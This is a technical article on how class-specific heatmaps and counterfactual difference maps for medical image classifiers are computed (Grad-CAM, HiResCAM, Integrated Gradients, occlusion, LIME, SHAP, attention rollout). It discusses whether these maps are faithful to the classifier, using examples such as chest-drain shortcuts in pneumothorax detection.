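# Class-specific heatmaps in medical imaging: how they are made and whether they show what the classifier uses

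## What a diagnostic classifier's heatmap claims to show

In medical imaging, a heatmap (or saliency map) scores each pixel or region of a scan by its importance to the output of a program that classifies scans. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay, with red for the highest scores. A heatmap is class-specific, or class-discriminative, when it marks the evidence for one diagnosis against the others, so the map changes with the diagnosis in question. Developers and doctors use these maps to check programs that run on millions of numbers nobody can interpret directly.

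Suppose a patient arrives short of breath and has a chest radiograph. A classifier returns "pneumothorax 0.91" and a heatmap with a red patch over the upper part of the left lung. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse and can be life-threatening. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) showed three radiologists 160 radiographs, first with only the classifier's score and then with a heatmap as well. The score and the heatmap come from separate calculations, although on screen the heatmap looks like the reason for the score.

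### From pixels to "0.91"

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns one number for each class. Its output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs labelled scans through the function and adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the labels. ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings that software extracted from the written radiology reports. Each label records whether a finding is present in the image, but not where it is. Training on such labels therefore doesn't reward the classifier for using the right part of the image. The red patch on a heatmap comes from a separate method applied after training.

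Most studies of heatmaps use one of two kinds of classifier. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and then further filters over the results, so that later layers respond to patterns in larger areas. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on the NIH data. It reduces a 320 by 320 pixel radiograph to a 10 by 10 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell, averages each number over the grid, and takes weighted sums of the averages. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (400 in the ViT-B/16 that the same researchers trained) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with a weighted mix of all the others, a mechanism called attention. One extra list, the class token, collects the information used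 in the final weighted sums.

In both families the weighted sum for a class is its class score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function converts a class score z into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns a score of 0 into 0.5, a score of 2.31 into 0.91, and a score of −2.31 into 0.09. Chest classifiers usually apply it to each finding separately because one patient can have several, so the outputs need not add up to 1. When the classes exclude each other, as types of brain tumour do, classifiers usually use the softmax function, which divides e^z for one class, where z is the class's score, by the sum of e^z over all classes. Under softmax, the probability of one class can rise simply because the score of another has fallen.

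An output of 0.91 means a 91% chance of pneumothorax only if the classifier is calibrated, so that among all cases given the output p, a fraction p have the disease. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) built a pneumothorax classifier on MedCLIP, a network already trained on radiographs and reports, and found its outputs overconfident (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). Ordinary training choices can cause overconfidence. Pneumothorax is rare in the NIH data, so Chapagai and colleagues gave each positive example eight times the weight of a negative one in the training error. A network that minimised such an error perfectly would give odds eight times too high. Its output of 0.91, or odds of about 10 to 1, would correspond to true odds of about 1.26 to 1, a chance of 56%.

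To get a yes or a no, someone has to choose a decision threshold, and the classifier flags every scan whose output is above it. Chapagai and colleagues used NIH data held out from training to choose the threshold for each finding that best balanced sensitivity (the share of patients with the finding whom the classifier flags) and precision (the share of flags that are right). A threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another. For edema, the sensitivity of their convolutional network fell from 0.424 on NIH radiographs to 0.008 on Stanford radiographs. Most heatmap methods use the class score and ignore the threshold, so a scan just below the threshold can have much the same red patch as one just above it.

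The usual summary of a classifier's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the disease whom the classifier flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On the NIH test set, the convolutional network averaged an AUROC of 0.847 over the 14 findings and the transformer averaged 0.837. For edema at Stanford, the convolutional network still reached 0.83, although it flagged almost nobody at the old threshold.

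A high AUROC does not mean that most flags are right. Only 36% of the convolutional network's flags on the NIH test set agreed with the labels. This is largely because the findings are rare; for example, only 940 of the 21,834 test radiographs are labelled pneumothorax. Some of the apparent errors are probably real findings missed by the labels, which were extracted from radiology reports. An AUROC also does not show which parts of the image produced the ranking, which is what a heatmap is meant to show.

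### Four ways to read the red patch

A viewer may take the patch to mean that the classifier's output depends on this region. The map's faithfulness is the degree to which that is true under a stated test, such as covering the region and seeing whether the output of 0.91 falls. The viewer may also conclude that the disease is in this region. Localization measures the spatial agreement between the map and a region that experts have marked. The patch is plausible if a clinician finds it reasonable. Finally, the patch may make the viewer more confident that the patient does have a pneumothorax, as the classifier predicted.

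Faithfulness is the hardest of these to define. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a faithful map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. The map is judged against the trained model, not the medical task, so even a weak classifier can have a faithful map. The paper's own classifier sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant with an accuracy of 0.57. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and so won't match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

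Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that using heatmaps assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Either assumption can be false for a radiograph classifier. If the score depends on a noise texture that one make of scanner leaves across the whole image, the heatmap has no particular region to highlight. If the score depends on a thin line only when the fine lung markings beyond it are missing, a heatmap cannot express that combination, because it gives each pixel a single number.

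Localization and plausibility are only loosely related, though researchers often use overlap with an expert's outline as a stand-in for clinical judgement. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, had six neurosurgeons rate heatmaps for a classifier that grades brain tumours. The share of a map's total importance that fell inside the tumour outline correlated at 0.43 with the doctors' average rating, and a second measure of overlap correlated at only 0.26. Plausibility also varies with the clinician who judges the map. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.16, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

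The pneumothorax case shows how the four can differ. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many radiographs labeled "pneumothorax" show a drain. A classifier can learn to respond to the drain. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. A letter that one hospital's equipment prints in the corner of its images can also be a shortcut.

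Suppose the red patch lies on a chest drain, and covering the drain lowers the classifier's score from 0.91 to 0.3. The map is faithful, but its localization is poor because the edge of the collapsed lung is elsewhere, and a radiologist will find the map unreasonable. The prediction may still be right, since people with chest drains usually have or have just had a pneumothorax. Wollek and colleagues, who saw some of their own maps mark chest tubes, suggest that a radiologist can confidently reject a prediction that rests on a tube alone. That would be a fair criticism of the classifier, but the rejected prediction would often be correct. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that one classifier's pneumothorax flags were right 90% of the time on radiographs with a drain and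 60% of the time on those without.

If the patch were instead at the edge of the collapsed lung, with the same classifier, covering it would not change the score, which would still come from the drain. The radiologist would approve the map because the patch is on the disease, and the prediction would be correct, but the map would be unfaithful and would hide the shortcut. The next patient may have an untreated pneumothorax and no drain, and the radiologist would have no warning that the classifier could miss it. Jacovi and Goldberg, who use the example of a judge consulting a prediction of reoffending, think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

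A map can also be faithful and plausible when the prediction is wrong. A skin fold can produce a line on a radiograph that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. If the classifier's score depends on that line, a faithful map marks it, and a hurried radiologist may well accept it as a sign of pneumothorax. But the patient has no pneumothorax, so there is no true location for the map to match.

Localization and faithfulness can also differ in real classifiers. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier in two ways, once normally and once with a penalty for heatmaps that did not move with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The penalty raised the share of maps whose highest point lay inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. The classifier trained with the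 penalty did better than the other on one of three faithfulness tests, worse on another and the same on the third. For pituitary tumours, both versions classified about 94% of the images correctly, yet fewer than 13% of the maps had their highest point in the tumour. The experiment used a single dataset, and earlier work had shown that tissue outside the tumour reveals the tumour type in these images. The low figure may therefore mean that the maps are poor, or that they correctly show a classifier using tissue outside the tumour. The localization score cannot distinguish between the two.

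In practice people conflate the four readings. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume that a heatmap was completely faithful and then accepted or rejected the classifier's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. This habit could improve decisions even if the maps were not faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better decisions with a heatmap therefore do not prove that it is faithful. For the doctors' habit to help, plausible maps would have to accompany correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but Chapagai and colleagues found that wrong flags usually had maps as anatomically plausible as those of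 correct ones.

### Patients or model

The phrase "the regions that separate pneumothorax from no pneumothorax" is also ambiguous. It can refer to how radiographs of patients with a pneumothorax differ on average from those of patients without one, in the visible edge of the lung, the missing lung markings beyond it and the number of drains. These differences exist whether or not anyone trains a classifier. The phrase can also refer to the rule that a particular classifier has learned, which may use only some of these differences.

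*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same choice for Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a model's output among its input features. Calculating a feature's share requires deciding how to replace the values of the features that are withheld. If the replacements ignore the correlations in the data, the result describes the model. If they respect those correlations, a feature that the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is better in general, and they compare the two on credit risk and biological discovery. An applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model did, while a biologist wants to know what is associated with the disease.

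The features that differ between groups are not always the ones a classifier uses. A classifier can fail to use a clear difference. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a classifier that performed about as well on radiographs without chest tubes, while the AUROC of the other models in the comparison fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. All the models were tested on the same patients, so the group difference was the same for each. A classifier can also depend on a feature that does not differ between the groups, if that feature helps cancel noise in one that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls such a feature a suppressor.

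A map's purpose determines which of the two it should describe. A developer who suspects a shortcut needs to see the classifier's rule, including its use of the drain. A researcher looking for an unknown sign of a disease needs the group difference. A map that is perfectly faithful to the classifier may mislead her, because a region can matter to the classifier without having any association with the disease. The radiologist with the breathless patient needs to know what is wrong with this one person, and neither the group difference nor the classifier's rule establishes that.

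Researchers have tested heatmaps in several ways, each of which bears on only some of the four readings. Mathematical proofs bear on faithfulness, and so do experiments that scramble a classifier's weights, since a map that stays the same afterwards cannot depend on what those weights had learned. Deletion and insertion tests address faithfulness more directly. They remove or restore image regions in order of their importance on the map and record how the output changes, though the results vary with what fills the removed regions. Comparison with radiologists' outlines measures localization. Planted signals, which are artificial marks in a known position, test localization and, once the experimenters have confirmed that the classifier relies on the mark, faithfulness too. Audits of real shortcuts, such as drains and printed letters, work the same way but give the experimenters less control.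 Clinicians' ratings measure plausibility. To find out whether a heatmap helps anyone recognise a wrong prediction, researchers have to compare the maps of correct and incorrect predictions, or have clinicians read scans with and without maps and count the errors.

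## How heatmaps for one class are computed from a trained classifier

A heatmap program takes a trained classifier with fixed weights, an image, and one number to explain, usually the class score. It then estimates how much each part of the image contributes to that number. Some methods calculate how the score responds to small changes in the pixels or in an inner layer of the network, while others cover parts of the image and run the classifier again. Some methods for transformers use the attention weights, which are the same for every diagnosis.

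Researchers introduced the basic methods between 2013 and 2020, and several are still in use. In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to chest radiographs, and Poolpol and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and five attention-based methods on breast MRI. Neither study included the oldest method, the input gradient, but most later methods rely on the same calculation.

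### Gradients at the pixels

If a classifier simply multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not that simple, but for very small changes to a given image it behaves almost as if it were. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this approximation to give pixel i the value

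M_i = |∂z_c/∂x_i|

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i and z_c is the score for class c. The gradient ∂z_c/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to work out the weight adjustments during training, computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, so computing the map takes a fraction of a second.

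The gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, which can differ from how much the feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single feature, x. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. The same may happen when a classifier is already certain that an image shows a pneumothorax.

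Pixel gradients also separate classes poorly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat for which guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient, produces nearly the same map for both animals. Simonyan's version also removes the gradient's sign by taking the absolute value, so a classifier with a single output produces identical maps for "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax".

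Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with the plateau. The method starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and blends it into the real image x in small steps. It averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example with the plateau, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the change of 2 gives the feature a credit of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The values for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, but how the total is divided among the pixels depends on the baseline. They found that 20 to 300 steps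 usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, so the map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as an input gradient.

The researchers tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In their example, the map showed a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion.

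### Maps from the last convolutional layer

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers. Each grid has high values where the image contains a particular pattern the network has learned to detect. In the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues, each grid position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value also depends on surrounding pixels. A heatmap made from these grids is therefore coarse, but the patterns at this depth are much more closely related to the diagnosis than single pixels are.

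Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer. Let A_k(u,v) be the value of feature map k at position (u,v), on a grid of H by W positions. The network averages each feature map, multiplies the average by a weight w_kc for class c, and adds a constant b_c, the bias:

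z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_kc × (1/HW) × Σ_uv A_k(u,v)

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result, so the same score is also

z_c = b_c + (1/HW) × Σ_uv [Σ_k w_kc × A_k(u,v)]

The expression in square brackets has one value for each position. This is the class activation map, M_c(u,v). Moving the bias and HW to the other side gives

Σ_uv M_c(u,v) = HW × (z_c − b_c)

The class score is therefore the map's average plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues added up the feature maps instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the class score. The map takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed everything in it. Chapagai and colleagues obtained the maps for all 14 findings from one forward pass. Older networks had different final layers, which Zhou and colleagues had to replace before retraining. This usually raised the classification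 error by one or two percentage points.

Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions. The first has a 4 at the top left, the second has a 2 at the bottom right, and all other values are 0. The weights are +1 and −1, and the bias is −0.5. The class activation map then has 4 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right, which sum to 2. The feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the probability is 0.5. The identity gives the same sum for the map, since the number of positions times the difference between the score and the bias is 4 × (0 + 0.5) = 2.

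Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed for convolutional networks with any kind of ending, replaces the weights w_kc with gradients. It runs the image forward through the network and then runs backpropagation from the class score to the chosen feature maps. For each feature map it averages the gradient over all positions:

α_kc = (1/HW) × Σ_uv ∂z_c/∂A_k(u,v)

It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and sets negative values to zero:

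L_c(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k α_kc × A_k(u,v))

Software enlarges the result to the size of the image and usually rescales it so that the highest value is 1. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is w_kc/HW at every position, so Grad-CAM is the positive part of the class activation map divided by HW.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want to see only what supports the class, and because negative regions probably belong to other classes. In the example, this deletes the −2 and leaves only the 4 (which becomes 1 after division by HW). The viewer sees a single hot spot from a classifier that is exactly undecided. Changing the number at the bottom right of the second feature map alters the prediction completely without altering the picture:

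| Bottom-right value in the second feature map | Class activation map: top left, bottom right | Score | Probability | Rescaled Grad-CAM: top left, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 4, −2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1, 0 |
| 20 | 4, −20 | −4.5 | 0.01 | 1, 0 |

Even overwhelming evidence against a pneumothorax can therefore be missing from the heatmap. Displaying the full map, with negative values in a second colour, would make this evidence visible without extra computation.

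### Why averaging the gradients can mislead

Averaging the gradients does no harm when a network pools its feature maps, because every position in a feature map then has the same gradient. Some networks have no such pooling and give each position its own weight. Suppose such a network has one 2 by 2 feature map with a 4 at the top left and bottom right. The top left has a weight of 1 and the other positions have a weight of 0, so the score depends only on the top left. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.25, multiplies the feature map by that average, and marks both corners equally. If the weight at the bottom right were −0.5, the average would still be positive, and Grad-CAM would mark that corner as evidence for the class even though it lowers the score.

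Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at the same position, and then adds up the feature maps:

H_c(u,v) = Σ_k ∂z_c/∂A_k(u,v) × A_k(u,v)

In the example, this gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. The method takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact when a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. The gradient at each position is then the weight for that position, so the products in the formula are the ones the network adds up to get the score, and they sum to z_c − b_c.

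The proof does not cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, and neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for them. When a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as standard DenseNets and ResNets do, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map once negative values are removed and the rest are rescaled. *On the evaluation of deep learning interpretability methods for medical images* therefore compares Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on radiographs and pathology images using networks that feed the feature maps straight into a linear layer, without average pooling.

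Grad-CAM maps can look better than HiResCAM maps despite being less exact. Draelos and Carin asked crowd workers to compare maps of everyday photographs from a network without pooling. For most types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1%). Draelos and Carin think this is because averaging spreads the map beyond the places the network used. The spreading can also move the map off the right organ. In two examples of lung abnormalities from a chest CT classifier, HiResCAM marked the lungs while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier had used the wrong organ. These two examples were chosen, so they don't show how often this happens.

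### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The program covers one patch r of the image, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls:

O_c(r) = z_c(x) − z_c(x with r covered)

Occlusion covers a square patch of the image, records how far the class score falls, then moves the patch and repeats. With a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time, a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels needs 19 × 19 = 361 runs of the classifier. A positive value means the score fell, so the covered area supported the class.

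Occlusion is easy to interpret because it directly measures how the classifier's output changes when part of the image is covered. But the result depends on the size of the patch and on what fills it. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that is duplicated elsewhere. If a chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung are each enough for a high score, covering either one changes little, and the map may show neither. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a way to get similar maps with far less computation, but across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps averaged only 0.254, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

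LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), divides the image into irregular patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its value on the heatmap. Their software uses 1,000 altered images by default, as did Chapagai and colleagues, so one map needs 1,000 runs of the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in medical images disrupts the division and produces superpixels of very different sizes, which changes the areas that LIME marks.

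SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on the Shapley value. If the features of an image are revealed one by one, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature appears, averaged over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Exact calculation is infeasible for images, since even one order takes 10,000 runs of the classifier for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so all SHAP heatmaps are approximations. Chapagai and colleagues used one that averages gradients between the radiograph and 50 others, much like Integrated Gradients with real images as baselines. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when both are computed exactly. If the output is the smaller of two features, with values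 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

### Attention maps in transformers

The vision transformer of Chapagai and colleagues has 401 tokens, one for each patch plus the class token. Every attention layer contains several 401-by-401 tables of weights for how much information each token takes from each of the others. The simplest attention map shows how much the class token takes from each patch in the last layer. This map leaves out the earlier layers, which have already mixed information between patches.

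Attention rollout combines all the layers. In its usual form it averages the tables within each layer to get a single table A. It then averages A with the identity matrix I, to account for the information that each token carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across the L layers:

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1, where Â = (A + I)/2

The class token's row in R, laid out as a grid, is the heatmap. It needs one forward pass and some matrix multiplication.

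This formula does not include the class. The network uses the weights that distinguish pneumothorax from edema only after the last layer, when it turns the class token into scores. Each radiograph therefore has one rollout map for all 14 findings. At best, the map shows which patches could have influenced the class token. A patch that lowered the pneumothorax score can be as bright as one that raised it. Poolpol and colleagues also note that rollout has no theoretical justification, even as an account of how information moves through the network.

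Gradient-weighted attention adds the missing class. One common form multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and averages the tables in each layer:

G_c = average of max(0, ∂z_c/∂A × A)

An attention weight now counts only if increasing it would raise the score for class c. Gradient Attention Rollout uses this class information when combining attention across layers, while Grad-SAM multiplies the attention tables by the gradients without tracing the flow from layer to layer. Each class needs its own backward pass.

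Grad-CAM can also run on a transformer, with patch tokens in place of positions in a feature map. Chapagai and colleagues used the tokens just before the last attention layer, because after that layer only the class token affects the scores and the gradients at the patch tokens would all be zero. The CAM identity does not hold because the network does not average its patches. The meaning of a location on the map is also less clear, since by the last layer each patch token contains information from all over the image.

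A method with a class in its formula may still make little use of it. Poolpol and colleagues tested this by averaging each method's maps over the three classes in their breast MRI data, using absolute gradients, to make class-independent versions. They then ran a deletion test on both versions and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better and deleting in random order scored 0.512. Without the class, Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409. But GMAR, another method that weights attention by gradients, scored 0.445 with the class and 0.444 without it, so its class-specific maps were no better on this test than its averaged map.

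### Score, probability or difference

A heatmap for one class shows evidence for that class, but the same evidence may also support another class. In CAM, all classes use the same feature maps and differ only in their weights, so a pattern with similarly high weights for two classes will be bright on both maps. A map is class-discriminative only to the extent that it leaves out such shared evidence. How much it leaves out depends on which quantity the map is computed to explain.

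Take a softmax classifier with two outputs, benign and malignant. The probability of malignant depends only on the difference between the scores:

p_mal = e^(z_mal) / (e^(z_mal) + e^(z_ben)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_mal − z_ben)))

Suppose the scores are 5 for malignant and 2.69 for benign. The difference is 2.31, and the predicted probability of malignancy is 0.91. Suppose also that the outline of the nodule, which the classifier needs to detect a nodule, adds 3 to each score. Without the outline, the scores would be 2 and −0.31, and the probability would still be 0.91. A heatmap of the malignant score would mark the outline strongly even though it has no effect on the prediction, while a heatmap of the difference would leave it blank.

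For CAM, input gradients and Integrated Gradients, the difference map is the malignant map minus the benign map. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the subtraction has to come before that step. A region that contributes −2 to the malignant score and −5 to the benign score favours malignant by 3, but it is zero on both finished maps, so subtracting those would miss it.

A classifier with a single sigmoid output doesn't have this problem. If z is the score for "positive", the probability of "negative" is 1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^z), which is the sigmoid of −z. All evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, so the map for "negative" is the map for "positive" with the signs reversed. In the 2 by 2 example, it has −4 at the top left and 2 at the bottom right, so Grad-CAM for "negative" would show only the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the gradient to find regions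 whose removal would make the network more confident in a class.

Most chest classifiers have a separate sigmoid output for each finding, so the map of the pneumothorax score contrasts pneumothorax with its absence rather than with other findings. If a drain raises the scores for both pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), it should appear on both maps.

The probability p is a third possible target. For two softmax classes, its gradient is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every pixel and disappears when software rescales the map, so an input-gradient map of the probability looks the same as one of the difference. The choice matters more with occlusion. If covering a region lowers the difference from 2.31 to −1.69, the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.16. The same 4-point drop from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only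 from 0.99995 to 0.998. An occlusion map of the probability is therefore nearly blank when the classifier is very confident, even if the covered region supplies much of the evidence.

The original papers differ in whether they use the class's score or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the score when they generated images typical of a class, so that the scores of other classes would not affect the result. Grad-CAM also uses the score. Sundararajan and colleagues defined Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1 and used the probability in their examples with photographs. Two studies that apply these methods with their original settings may therefore be explaining different outputs.

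With more than two classes, there are several ways to make the comparison. Wang and Wang proposed one in 2022, which Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested again. It subtracts from the map φ_t of the target class t a weighted average of the maps of all the other classes s:

φ_t − Σ_s α_s × φ_s, where α_s = e^(z_s) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k except t)

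The highest-scoring other class gets the most weight. For gradient-based maps, the result is proportional to the gradient of the softmax probability, so the only change needed is to start backpropagation after the softmax function instead of before it.

Contrastive attribution, as this approach is called, is older. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) examined layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers to give each pixel a share of it. On a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the method gave the same map for both animals, while the contrastive version for "zebra" marked only the zebra. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review, still found very few contrastive methods.

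Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main results of Wang and Wang. On nine networks, changing pixels according to ordinary gradient maps raised the class score, while changing them according to the contrastive maps raised the probability and the accuracy. They also trained a network to identify bird species and chose pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species had a 0.288 share of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the second species raised this share to 0.461, and doing the same with the contrastive version of Grad-CAM raised it to 0.759. This measure favours the contrastive maps because it tests the same comparison they are built to explain. Telling similar birds apart resembles telling a benign lesion from a malignant one, but these experiments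 included no medical images.

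## Difference maps between diseased and healthy versions of a scan

Ideally, a radiologist would see what a disease has changed in a patient's body by comparing the current scan with one from before the illness. That earlier scan often doesn't exist, but a generative network, which produces images instead of classifying them, can make a substitute. It takes in the diseased scan and returns a version without the disease. This version is a counterfactual image, meaning a scan altered as little as possible so that it falls in another class. Subtracting one image from the other, pixel by pixel, gives a difference map.

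A difference map can show the kind of change as well as its location. Covering the heart on a radiograph may reveal that a classifier's score depends on the heart, but a counterfactual image can show the heart's outline moving inwards. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) make a similar point in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, where they explain that deleting a diagnostic region from a brain scan leaves an image with no clear diagnosis and doesn't show whether the structure had grown or shrunk.

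Some methods make difference maps by comparing groups of patients without using a classifier, so their maps don't explain one. Others use a given classifier to steer the generated image. Attri-Net, a more recent design, makes its diagnosis from the difference map itself.

### What the training rewards

A counterfactual image has to look real, belong to the other class and otherwise stay close to the original. *CounteRGAN* (2020) illustrates how methods can fail these requirements with an example of two imaginary societies whose members differ in height and weight. An existing method changed each person's height and weight enough to switch the classifier's prediction, but produced combinations that nobody in the other society had. A standard generative network produced realistic members of the other society, but nearly the same one for every starting person.

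Many methods for images use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the critic, or discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In VA-GAN, the method of Baumgartner and colleagues, the generator M takes a diseased scan x and outputs a map M(x). Adding the map to the scan gives the counterfactual image, so the map is the difference itself. Training minimises the following quantity over M while maximising it over the critic D:

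mean of D(x) over real baseline scans − mean of D(x + M(x)) over diseased scans + λ × mean of Σ_i |M_i(x)|

The baseline scans come from people without the disease, or with a milder condition. The critic, D, scores each image and is trained to widen the gap between the scores of real baseline scans and generated ones, while the generator is trained to narrow it. Because D's steepness is limited, the gap estimates the distance between the two sets of images. All the real examples come from the baseline class, so the critic can detect a scan that still shows the disease as easily as one that looks artificial. The first two terms therefore cover both realism and the change of class.

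The last term adds up the absolute changes to all pixels and keeps the map small. Without it, the generator could turn the patient's brain into a different person's healthy brain. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) observes that an image with such large changes explains no more than a picture of another member of the opposite class. Another way to preserve the patient's anatomy is cycle consistency, which requires that translating an image to the other class and back returns the original. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) uses this to make a healthy version of a scan, then trains a second network to produce the map that turns one into the other.

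When the aim is to explain a particular classifier f, the change of class needs its own term. *DISSECT* (2021) describes the one in progressive exaggeration, a method by Singla and colleagues. The user requests an output α, and training penalises the distance between α and the classifier's actual output p for the generated image:

α × ln(α/p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

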